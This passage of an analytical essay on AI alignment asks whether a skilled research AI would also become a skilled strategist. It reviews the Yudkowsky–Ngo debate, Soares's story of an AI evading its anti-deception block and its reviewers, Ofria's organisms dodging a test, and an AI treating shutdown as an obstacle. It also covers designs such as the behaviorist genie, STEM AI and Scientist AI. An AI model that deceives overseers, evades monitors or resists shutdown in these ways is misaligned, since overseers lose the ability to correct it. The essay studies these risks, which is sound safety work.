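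Human evolution is also Yudkowsky's main evidence that skills carry over. Natural selection favored skill at making stone tools and scheming against rivals, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear engineering, which was never selected for. But in this example the ability to scheme came before science. A research assistant would be harder to keep safe if skill at science brought skill at scheming, and the human case is much weaker evidence for that.

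People may also generalise unusually well for a reason that does not apply to AI. Ngo pointed out that genes carry too little information to pass on what parents know about the world, so each child has to learn it again. This favours brains that can learn many things. A neural network keeps what it learned in training and can rely much more on specific patterns. Yudkowsky agreed that this limit on inheritance helps explain why people generalise.

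To predict what training would produce in a system learning to design molecular machines, Ngo proposed comparing the extra reward it would get from starting to model people with the extra reward from becoming a better engineer. If modelling people brings little reward, training should produce little of it. Yudkowsky replied that people developed nuclear power without having been rewarded for it. Ngo's comparison still seems useful for a system trained only on enzyme measurements, where modelling people would bring no reward. It is much less reassuring for a language model, which is first trained to predict human writing and so is rewarded for modelling people from the start.

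They also disagreed about whether a small amount of a dangerous ability is safe. Ngo suggested that an AI might have only a shallow grasp of how to affect the world. For example, developers could train it on experiments lasting hours or days, and it might lose track of its purpose if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. It was also an increase in one ability, the length of text a model can use, so it gives little reason to expect an unrelated ability to appear.

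Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that even 1% would be lethal in a system that could design molecular machines. He also thought the AI would not divide its work in this way, because a system that selects outputs for their results has no reason to treat an honest instruction to a chemist as different in kind from a misleading one. Ngo accepted that the two were not fundamentally different in kind, but thought a system could still do far more of one than the other.

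Part of the disagreement is hard to assess because Yudkowsky did not manage to explain what the shared patterns are. He said that teaching them might take exercises, as in mathematics, which he had not worked out. He compared his critics to people who design a perpetual motion machine and, when someone refutes it, design a more complicated one. Critics may look this way to someone who has seen a real common structure, but the comparison gives others little to check.

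Yudkowsky thought people underestimate how much abilities have in common when they don't know how those abilities work. Ngo replied that ignorance also leads people to lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes and ears and assumes that any thinking being must both see and hear.

The history of AI offers some support for Ngo. He began *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later statement of his position, by observing that AI systems had met several famous challenges, including chess, while being far less general than people had expected they would need to be. AlphaZero and AlphaTensor both fit this pattern. Yudkowsky did not deny that narrow systems can outperform people, but he doubted that they could do the hardest engineering, where he expected problems different in kind from those they had solved.

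### Training an AI not to think about deception

A developer might accept that a capable research AI will have the ability to deceive, and try to train it never to use that ability. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this is likely to fail. His argument has three premises:

1. Deceiving its operators would in fact help the AI achieve its objectives. This is a fact about the AI's situation, and it holds even if nothing in the AI inclines it towards deceit.
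2. General methods of thinking, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form, are good at finding useful facts and exploiting them. They can combine to exploit this fact even though none of them is deceptive in itself.
3. Training the AI not to combine its methods in new ways would cripple it, whereas training it to avoid openly deceptive thoughts costs it little.

Soares concludes that penalising deceptive thoughts may seem to work on an immature AI, then fail as the AI learns more general methods. Early success is therefore little evidence that the penalties will keep working.

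He illustrates this with an AI that plans biology experiments for people to carry out. Its developers trained it against deception, and an internal block now stops any thought that leads toward deception, including the thought that people review its requests. The AI is about to send its longest list of experiments so far. While checking the plan for flaws, it finds that long lists have led to disproportionately long delays.

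The delays occur because people are reading the lists and deciding whether to reject them. But the developers have kept all the rejections out of the AI's memory so that it would not learn to resist interruption. It can observe only that longer lists have longer delays. By extrapolating, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the new list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

The AI tries to find out what causes the delays, but the block keeps stopping its thoughts. A process that monitors for stalled work treats this as an ordinary fault and restates the problem as an abstract graph of points joined by weighted links. Some points stand for the operators, and the weights represent how carefully each tends to check the AI's work. The AI then searches the graph with methods it has practised on strategy games and network routing, and finds a schedule for its requests that avoids the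 delay. The block does not respond to the graph, and changing it to respond might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games.

In the story's second stage, the monitoring process translates the solution back into laboratory terms to identify what was missing. It finds no gap in the AI's knowledge, so it begins to investigate why certain thoughts fail. This investigation leads the AI toward discovering its own restrictions.

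Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect a real AI to reason in such readable steps. He claims only that an AI must have some methods for solving hard problems and that, whatever those methods are, they will combine in ways its developers did not intend. An extreme case is an AI that decides a task is beyond it and writes another AI to do the work. If it fails to copy the block into the new AI, it has removed the block without having a deceptive thought. This case matters for alignment research because that work involves building and training other models.

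The missing rejections also show why it is hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. The developers removed every direct record of the rejections, but the timing of the accepted requests still contained a pattern. They could not simply remove the timings too, because an AI that plans experiments needs to know how long they take. Withholding facts about people to separate research from strategy would run into this problem whenever the research data contained traces of what people did.

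### What the argument assumes

Soares's argument is mainly about disposition. The AI in the story already has the methods it needs for evasion, including practice at strategy games, and training only discourages it from using them in one form. If the argument is right, a developer cannot make a capable AI safe just by penalising the first signs of deceit. It doesn't follow that a system trained only on enzymes and network routing would learn to outwit people.

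The example is still relevant to capability because it illustrates how an AI might rebuild a removed ability by studying its operators as it would any unknown mechanism, without considering what they want or believe. Ordinary research planning is enough for this, provided the AI has the records and a reason to examine them.

The argument assumes that deception serves the AI's objectives, which gives the AI a reason to look for ways to deceive. In the story, the AI is trying to get experiments done, and review delays them. In an enzyme campaign where the AI sends designs to an automated instrument and receives measurements, there is nobody to deceive. Where people do review the work, *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) suggests that deceiving them could help with many tasks, if only by avoiding a slow check. Soares says one solution would be to build an AI for which the assumption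 is false, so that it could ask itself whether to deceive its operators and correctly answer no. This would mean giving it aims that deception does not serve, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

The story is weaker as evidence that a good researcher would be a good strategist. The graph gives each operator a fixed tendency to check carefully, so the AI can plan around the operators as it would around any other fixed part of its environment. Its solution works as long as they do not respond. If they noticed an odd pattern in the requests and changed how they reviewed requests, the AI would need to collect new data or predict what the operators would infer and do next. Only that prediction requires strategic reasoning, and the story ends before the AI needs to make it.

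Even simple programs can evade an overseer without any such model. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* retells an experiment from around 2000 by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he had the simulation test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there and resume on release. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms began to speed up at random, so some passed by luck. He solved the problem by monitoring replication in the main environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

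The organisms had no beliefs about Ofria, yet their population got around his test and then his attempt to improve it. Mutation and selection achieved what a strategist would achieve by reasoning, but only through a great many failures. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* warns that an AI that tries out different approaches during a long deployment might do something similar. But a research assistant whose supervisors investigate every suspicious request can't rely on many failed attempts. Skill at predicting people's responses should matter much more against alert supervisors than it did against Ofria's test.

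Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, questioned the story on other grounds. He thought people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than to penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major AI companies who seemed to consider penalties a plausible plan. He expected faithful reporting to face a similar difficulty, because an AI may understand its own workings but not care about reporting them. Xu also asked why an AI would get round its block by translating the problem into a graph when a more mundane method should be easier to find. Soares called this a fine question but did not settle it.

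Another objection is that the AI in the story has a block against deception but no aim of being honest, so when the block fails, nothing else in the AI prevents it from deceiving. An AI that wanted its operators to understand what it was doing could translate the proposed schedule back into laboratory terms and check whether it would mislead them. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* proposes a solution of this kind, in which developers find an AI's internal representation of its goals and steer it towards goals that include not deceiving people. The AI would then use its intelligence to notice accidental deception as well as to solve problems.

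Defenders of Soares's argument can reply that developers don't know how to instil such an aim. Developers can penalise only what they detect, so the penalties may teach the AI to avoid certain thoughts without teaching it what was wrong with them. As the AI becomes more capable, it may treat that avoidance as a fault to work around, as it does in the story. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* likewise predicts that its own solution will be difficult.

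To reliably avoid misleading people, the AI in this objection must be able to predict what would mislead them, which is much of what it would need to mislead them on purpose. It would be safe because of what it wanted, but its strategic ability would not have been removed, and it could still outwit its supervisors. In Soares's other route to safety, which is closer to separation, developers would make sure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that reveals that deception is useful. He thinks this is possible in principle if they understand the AI's thinking very well. They might approve each subject it may think about, and have people review any new combination of methods that sharply improves its expected success.

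### Long tasks and wanting things

Premises about an AI's objectives apply only if the AI has objectives, and some people doubt that a research assistant must have any. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argues that a large engineering project meets one unexpected obstacle after another, and a system that switched to a new target each time would rarely finish. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to the same target.

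Soares says that such a system wants the outcome "in the behaviorist sense", meaning only that it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. He does not claim that the system has feelings or works like a human mind.

He adds that the system's goal need not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. Similarly, an AI might succeed in training while pursuing a goal that was only correlated with success there. If its developers later tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to remove. Such a goal would provide the objective that deception serves in *Deep Deceptiveness*.

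Soares's argument concerns systems that can carry out long and difficult work by themselves. To do original research, such a system has to choose actions for their likely results, and choose differently when they fail. A language model that predicts text may be very useful without appearing to pursue anything, but the harmlessness of a less capable model does not show that a more capable one could do research without choosing actions in this way. Avoiding training methods that openly reward reaching goals does not help either, if any method that produces a first-rate researcher must also produce the ability to pursue goals.

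*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports preliminary tests of whether simple abilities such as persistence and adaptability predict how well AI agents perform on harder work. Scores on a short adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems (1 would be a perfect correlation). Three other short tests had correlations above 0.8. This fits the idea that long tasks depend on adjusting to obstacles. But more capable models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce high correlations even between abilities that work differently. Repairing software also involves no opponent, so the results provide little evidence about strategic reasoning.

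In the comments on Soares's essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one commenter objected that success at long tasks does not imply that an AI has desires. Another replied that wanting is a matter of degree, and that the language models of the time already wanted things when suitably trained and prompted, especially inside a program that let them act repeatedly.

If wanting means this little, it may not be dangerous. A model could pursue one goal when a chemist asks for a better enzyme and another when a programmer asks for a repair, and have no lasting goal that deceiving either of them would serve. Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect that a strong researcher can pursue goals, but it takes a further argument to show that it would always pursue the same one. One such argument is that goals that change with the context interfere with long projects,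 so training on long projects would favour consistent goals. Reasoning alone cannot settle how strong this pressure is or whether it outlasts a single project.

A reviewer of the essay accepted that long-range competence and persistence are largely the same observation, which worries people concerned with safety and pleases companies that want AI to run projects. But the reviewer named three ways in which the result might still be safe:

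- The AI could want to finish the project and also want to act with integrity, with the second desire winning when they conflict.
- Developers could build its desire to finish so that turning against them never looked attractive, even in new situations.
- People could decide not to build AI that carries out long projects by itself, and keep humans making decisions along the way.

The last option would divide research planning between the AI and its supervisors. The AI might propose the next experiment while people ranked the research directions and decided when to change course. This would reduce the AI's need for lasting goals, but it would lose some of the speed that makes automated research attractive, and there would be economic pressure to abandon the arrangement.

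Persistence also does not require a model of an opponent. AlphaTensor wants, in Soares's sense, a short method of multiplying matrices, because it works towards one from whatever array it has reached. It does not need to predict what people will do. People become obstacles when they can review, refuse or shut down the work, and they may change their behaviour once they notice that the AI is avoiding them. A persistent AI would then have a reason to learn strategic reasoning. Soares's argument does not show that skill with other obstacles would be enough for the AI to learn it, or how quickly the AI could learn it while people were watching.

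## Arguments and designs that keep the modelling of minds apart

If people can obstruct an AI's work, the AI has a reason to learn how they think. Several researchers have proposed designs that would make this harder or less dangerous. Some of these designs keep detailed knowledge of minds out of the AI, while another allows the knowledge but gives the AI no goals to use it for.

Carlsmith's 2022 distinction between agentic planning and strategic awareness helps to compare these designs. Agentic planning is making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness is having a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. He worried mainly about highly capable systems that have both. A program may plan enzyme experiments without any strategic awareness, while a historian who studies coups may have a lot of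 it but never act on it.

All the designs below try to get useful research from a system that lacks one of these two properties. The designs are also relevant to strategic reasoning, which needs an opponent model and a planner that uses it. Strategic awareness differs slightly from having an opponent model, since an AI could know that power is useful without being able to predict anyone's next move. But an AI that couldn't model minds in detail would be weak at both.

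### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is a design for keeping a very capable AI away from one dangerous topic, the detailed workings of minds. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its users. The behaviorist version is allowed to model material objects and technology in any detail, but it can use only an approved set of restricted models for minds. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who considered it unscientific to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

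The restriction is aimed at several dangers. A genie with only a crude model of its programmers would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. It would also be unlikely to simulate a person so faithfully that the simulation could suffer, which alignment researchers call mindcrime. The restriction also covers AI minds, including to some extent the genie's own, so the genie would find it harder to improve itself. It could still do engineering, which according to Arbital might be enough for some achievements that would change the world's prospects.

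To enforce the ban, developers need a way to tell when a problem is turning into a problem about minds. Blocking questions about psychology would not be enough, because people affect so much else. An AI that forecasts a city's electricity use is already modelling the people who live there. Arbital considers two approaches:

- The AI detects such problems itself and handles them with the approved models. It must also preserve the ban whenever it changes its own code.
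- Engineers build the AI from algorithms they understand, prevent it from improving itself, and approve each subject before it may think about it. This could require an enormous amount of checking. If the AI tried to open a new subject involving people every second, someone would have to review every attempt.

The AI might have a special model of its programmers, detailed enough for it to interpret some of their intentions but too crude for it to manipulate them. It is unclear where that line would fall, since interpreting an instruction means working out what somebody wants. A ban on modelling alien civilisations should be much easier. Leaving people out would damage much of the AI's picture of the world, but leaving out aliens should not, since nobody has seen any.

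Arbital acknowledges that the restriction is severe. It would block several obvious ways to make progress on alignment, including on identifying what people value, and this matters even when the AI has only a limited command to carry out. Developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, such as getting it to accept correction.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the article that the idea was too improbable to be worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would take exceptional coordination, and only after every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If developers could control an AI only as long as it didn't think about people, he would take this as a sign that something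 was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in another way.

Christiano's second point is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker reason not to use it as one safeguard among several. Suppose developers have three safeguards that each work in 60% of accidents, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. At least one works in 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of accidents if they fail independently, but in only 60% if they always fail together. An AI's ignorance of people could therefore be valuable if the AI remained ignorant even when its training in good behaviour had failed.

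### Auditing an AI that has no model of its auditors

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more work on AI that does not model people. They use "human models" to mean models of what people value or approve of, and more broadly of how people think and behave. One of their main arguments applies even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

In one thought experiment, developers want an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They think they have probably made the AI safe, but aren't sure. They test it on invented data about an ordinary city and then about stranger ones. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and measurements. The developers then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

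Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a transit design more if the AI that produced it had no human model. An AI that knows only about transit can make a design look good mainly by making it good. If it also knows what reviewers approve of, it can produce a design that appeals to them but works badly, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to check it with. Similarly, a high mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student studied past exam papers instead.

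Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the designs an AI might submit are good, and reviewers approve all the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%. If the AI has learned what reviewers look for, and they approve 90% of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45) ≈ 53%. The review is then almost useless, since 50% of the designs were good to begin with. The auditor whose subject recognised the test had a similar problem, but here the AI only needs to have learned to seek approval.

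Keeping human models out of the AI would not completely solve the problem. If reviewers reject a flawed design, developers will change the AI and try again, and over many rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because selection by reviewers happens far less often than selection inside an AI that compares huge numbers of possible designs.

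They also worry about ordinary programming errors. A mistake in an AI that represents what people want could do more harm than one in an AI that represents only puzzles, since it could direct the AI towards what people most dislike. OpenAI had a mild accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A bug reversed the reward, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text because the raters had been told to score such text very low. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

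Their argument about manipulation bears more directly on strategic reasoning. An AI with a good model of human psychology could predict which mistakes its supervisors will make, what they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

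One critic replied with the example of a police analyst who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. It would be odd to stop the project because the model was too close to a system for committing the perfect crime. The example shows that a prediction about people can be harmless when nothing uses it to choose actions. It is less reassuring about an AI that already plans well, which could use the same predictions to decide which crime to commit.

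### What an AI without human models could be used for

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their approach faces serious difficulties. One is that even if an AI could prove theorems or manufacture things atom by atom, it is not obvious how people would use it to bring about a good future. They would have to turn their aims into precise tasks that make no reference to people, and written specifications usually leave out something that matters. Developers often avoid this problem by letting the AI learn what people mean, but this requires the AI to model people.

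Another difficulty is that information about people leaks into tasks that seem unrelated to them. The designer of a transit system has to know something about its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever wrote it. Soares's story in *Deep Deceptiveness* involves a similar leak, in which delays reveal the reviews that the developers tried to hide.

Some critics concluded that only fundamental physics is free of human concepts. A defender answered that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, rather than to achieve complete independence from people. It is harder to answer the objection that pressure to reduce human modelling might remove explicit models of people but leave implicit ones that developers can't easily find. An AI might then model its supervisors through patterns that nobody recognises as being about people.

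The final difficulty is competition, because modelling people may be the best way to do many valuable tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to form models of people than one trained on text and video made by people. Language models learn from human text, so developers who wanted to avoid modelling people would have to give up the most successful current method or find a way to remove what a language model has learned about people.

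Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought the loss of usefulness was unavoidable. People want very few of the things an AI could do, and each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one behaviour from about a million. In Shah's view, the most useful AI will be the one that has the most of this information and interprets it correctly, so it will understand people very well. This seems right for a general assistant, but it matters less for a task whose goal people can measure from outside, such as raising an enzyme's yield. Shah gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example of scientific AI without human models.

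### Whether human oversight teaches an AI about people

In a conversation with Garrabrant published in 2021, Shah began with the view that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. On this view, developers could train a physics AI with human feedback without teaching it much about people.

They had in mind iterated amplification, a method in which people break hard questions into easier ones and an AI learns from how they do it. In many methods of this kind, people judge the AI's reasoning as well as its answer. Garrabrant argued that this gives the AI more information about people, even when the task is physics, because its reasoning has to satisfy a human judge. Shah found this plausible and revised his view. He guessed, using a number he said he had made up, that such feedback might multiply the information about people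 in a physics AI by ten, while it might add 1% in a sales AI, which has to understand customers anyway.

Shah objects that if human oversight of an AI's reasoning teaches it about people, developers who avoid human models must give up that oversight, which could otherwise make the AI much safer. Without it, the AI would have to discover how to reason through something like evolution, and it might arrive at methods that people find alien and hard to check.

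Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk but thought that an AI's ignorance of people made a different kind of oversight easier. If an AI is supposed to think only about physics, developers with tools for reading its thoughts can treat any detailed thought about people as a warning sign. If it is allowed to model people, they have to distinguish harmless modelling from preparation for manipulation. Garrabrant thought that 20 years of hard work might make it possible to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of making the finer distinction. He had come to think that this difficulty was the important sense in which modelling people is close to manipulating them. This argument is better than the one in the essay because it holds even if an AI that models people is unlikely to start manipulating them.

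It also requires a weaker form of separability. Developers would only have to notice when a research AI started working out how people think, rather than prove that it never could. But they would need tools that could detect this however the AI represents people. The AI in Soares's story, for example, represents its operators as points in an abstract graph.

Shah mostly agreed that an AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them, because it couldn't successfully fake cooperation for long enough to become able to take over. He was much more worried about far more capable systems. If such an AI had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and use that knowledge. Garrabrant did not want to rely on these systems forever either, but he hoped they might produce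 some technology that helped people find a more lasting solution.

Garrabrant gave this approach a small but non-negligible chance of being enough to save the world, and Shah was somewhat more pessimistic. They disagreed mainly about the alternatives. Shah thought a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, while Garrabrant distrusted every available plan and wanted researchers to explore several.

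Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had proposed a more specific version of the idea, STEM AI, in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. The model could work on protein folding or nanotechnology, which might be valuable enough to make up for the tasks it couldn't do. But Hubinger warned that even a model limited to these subjects might create other models without that limit.

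Hubinger compared eleven proposals and thought STEM AI was the only one developers couldn't use for alignment research, because its safety depends on never modelling people, which rules out working on how to align AI with them. It might also make matters worse by producing technology that helps others build advanced AI without helping them make it safe. Developers could partly remedy this by using it to work on technologies that might indirectly help with alignment, such as simulating a human brain in a computer, though he was unsure how much that would achieve.

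### Scientist AI

The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose removing an AI's goals rather than its understanding of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities. It could form theories about any subject, including how deceptive agents behave.

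The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that fit the data well and are short to state. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging all the theories' predictions according to their weights. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system reports a substantial chance of harm instead of picking one theory. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

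Bengio and colleagues also want a Scientist AI to distinguish what is true from what people say. A language model that reads a claim many times may learn to repeat it. A Scientist AI would treat the text as evidence that someone wrote the claim, and would consider possible causes, such as the claim being true or the author having a reason to lie. This requires a good deal of theory of mind, so an AI barred from modelling authors' intentions would be worse at judging what they wrote.

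To choose experiments, the system uses expected information gain. There are usually too many possible experiments to compare them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose them at random, with more informative experiments coming up more often. A second network would estimate how informative each one is. It would learn from simulated data, produced in three steps:

1. The experiment-proposing network suggests a candidate experiment.
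2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, according to the theories' current weights.
3. It draws a result that would be likely if that theory were true and someone ran the experiment.

People then carry out the chosen experiments, or simulate them, and add the results to the data. The networks learn to choose experiments without any reward for changing the world. The most "informative" plan might still involve tampering with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such plans from the permitted experiments and have the system treat its own computation as outside the world it reasons about.

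This covers only part of research planning, since expected information gain does not determine which uncertainties matter most. A Scientist AI could supply probabilities to help people decide that, but people would have to supply the aims. There is also little evidence yet that the design would work on a large scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specialised subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems.

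### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a simple program that repeatedly queries it for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and adds the outcome to the next query. If the system predicted people's behaviour well, the result could be a capable strategist, because the predictions would serve as its opponent model.

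Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their main answer is to use another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements. The guardrail could work well where a trustworthy company controls access, but it would not stop someone who stole the system and removed the guardrail.

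Bengio and colleagues say more about how an agent could emerge by accident. A system that answers questions can affect the world through the people who read its answers, and sometimes more than one answer would prove correct. If a forecast of a bank run would cause one, and a forecast of calm would prevent it, the system could determine the outcome by choosing which forecast to give. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask about an imaginary world in which nobody acts on the answer. They would also train the system so that each question has a single correct probability, so it cannot choose an answer for its effects. This works only if the question is consistent with what the system knows, because any answer can follow from contradictory assumptions.

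Bengio and colleagues also think that hidden goals are unlikely to develop in the world model, since a theory that contains them takes longer to state. Ten extra bits make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely before the system considers the data. This argument applies to a system that follows the ideal calculation closely, but real networks only approximate it. They expect more computing power to improve the approximation, but they say that the threat needs more research.

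The design therefore offers much more protection against an AI that develops bad aims than against a person who has them. It aims to remove the AI's disposition to outwit people but keeps most of its capability to do so. This makes it a weak example of separability, though it may be a good plan for safety.

### Studying a deceptive AI with each design

The behaviorist genie would be poorly suited to auditing other AIs because its ban on modelling minds covers AI minds. If its approved models included simple links between stimulus and response, it could still model a suspect AI's fixed habits, but it could not keep up with one that reasoned about what the auditor would try next.

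Kumar and Garrabrant's restriction applies to people, but it would also limit how an AI could study deceptive AIs. A deceptive AI has to predict what its supervisors will check and believe, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to model those supervisors indirectly. STEM AI has the same problem in a stricter form.

A member of the audience at Garrabrant and Shah's conversation asked whether an AI could safely reason about agents in general, since alignment research might require nothing more. He worried that such an AI might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant thought reasoning about agents in general was already frightening, though less so than reasoning about people, and that any very powerful system might need it. Shah said developers who wanted to rule out all reasoning useful for a takeover should probably rule out reasoning about agents in general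 too. They would then lose most of what an investigator of deceptive AI needs.

Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to understand deceptive agents, so it is much better suited to the task. It would not assume that a suspect's assurances were true, and if its theories allowed for a suspect that usually recognises a test, it would treat the test's result as weak evidence.

However, the Scientist AI's safeguard of assuming that nobody will act on its answer could make its advice worse. Suppose an auditor asks it which of two tests to run, and the suspect can work out what it will recommend, so the suspect's preparations depend on the recommendation. The Scientist AI would predict how the suspect prepares for some other auditor, and could recommend the wrong test. The auditor could instead describe the situation as a game and ask for the equilibrium policy, which is a question in mathematics.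 But the Scientist AI would then be doing strategic reasoning for the auditor, and the auditor's safety would depend on the Scientist AI having no goals of its own.

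## What studies of people show

Good scientists differ in how well they read other people, so studies of people can help show whether someone could be a capable researcher but a poor strategist. Most of these studies compare how people play strategic games with how they score on tests of abstract reasoning. Researchers need abstract reasoning, but the tests don't involve choosing experiments, so they don't measure research planning itself.

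### The beauty contest and level-k reasoning

Economists often study strategic reasoning with a number game called the beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader who came closest to the average choice. To win, a reader had to guess which faces the others would pick, while the others were making the same kind of guess. In the laboratory version, each player chooses a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

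Level-k reasoning describes how many steps a player thinks through:

- A level-0 player picks at random, so these players average about 50.
- A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33.
- A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and picks two-thirds of 33, or 22.
- A level-3 player picks two-thirds of 22, or about 15.

Someone who continued this reasoning forever would pick 0, the equilibrium. Level 1 here corresponds to level 0 in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, where a level-0 agent already plans but treats others as noise.

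Picking 0 in the "beauty contest" game is usually a mistake. Pantelis and Kennedy (2017) report in *Autism does not limit strategic thinking in the "beauty contest" game* that averages typically fall between 25 and 35, so the winning number is around 20. When they ran the game with 250 psychology students, the average was 36.4 and the winning number was 24. A player who relied only on the mathematics and picked 0 would have lost to one who correctly guessed how far the other students would take the reasoning.

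Level 1 doesn't require theory of mind, because the player only has to expect the others to choose numbers at random. Pantelis and Kennedy argue that level 2 probably does, since the player has to consider what the others believe. They asked the students whether they would have answered differently if the other players had a condition that made it hard for them to see other people's perspectives. Someone at level 2 or above should say yes. About 74% said no, and a statistical model independently placed 66% at level 0 or 1. The students who said yes had chosen lower numbers to begin with, averaging 29.6 compared with 38.8 for the rest. When they imagined opponents with the condition, they raised their average to 41.

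### Abstract reasoning and theory of mind as predictors

If strategic reasoning is one use of a general problem-solving ability, people who solve abstract puzzles well should also do well against opponents. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested this with 780 students at the University of Arizona. The students first took a Raven test, finding the missing piece in a series of visual patterns, and then played ten rounds of the beauty contest in fixed groups of three. The target was 70% of the average, and the prize was $6 per round. After each round they saw everyone's number. They also knew whether each member of the group had scored in the top or bottom half on the puzzles.

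In the first round, the high scorers chose 42.9 on average and the low scorers 43.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap grew with practice, and by the final round the average was 4.3 in groups of high scorers and 8.2 in groups of low scorers. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29% of cases in the high-scoring groups and 13% in the low-scoring groups.

In mixed groups, high and low scorers chose similar numbers on average, but the high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds because they were better at choosing the right number at the right time. Gill and Prowse estimate that even high scorers, when playing each other, could have earned about $4.60 more on average by reasoning at the best level for their group.

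Gill and Prowse estimated each player's level in repeated play, defining level 0 as copying the previous round's average. If that average was 40, a level-1 player would choose 28 and a level-2 player about 20. High scorers playing each other averaged level 1.97, compared with 1.63 for low scorers playing each other.

These results support the general-faculty view, because skill at a puzzle without opponents predicted success against people. But the advantage was only about a third of a level, and some of it may not have come from predicting what opponents were thinking. It did not appear in the first round, when players could rely only on their idea of how others would think. In later rounds, a player could do well by noticing that the target kept falling and extrapolating, as a chemist might from a series of measurements.

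One finding does suggest that the high scorers were modelling their opponents. The high scorers reasoned at a higher level in groups with more high scorers (1.97 compared with 1.76), even after allowing for how those opponents had played in the previous round. The low scorers did not adjust in this way.

Personality mattered as well as puzzle-solving. Among 270 students who answered personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones learned faster, although cognitive ability had an effect about 75% larger. Psychologists have linked agreeableness to better theory of mind, which could explain part of its effect.

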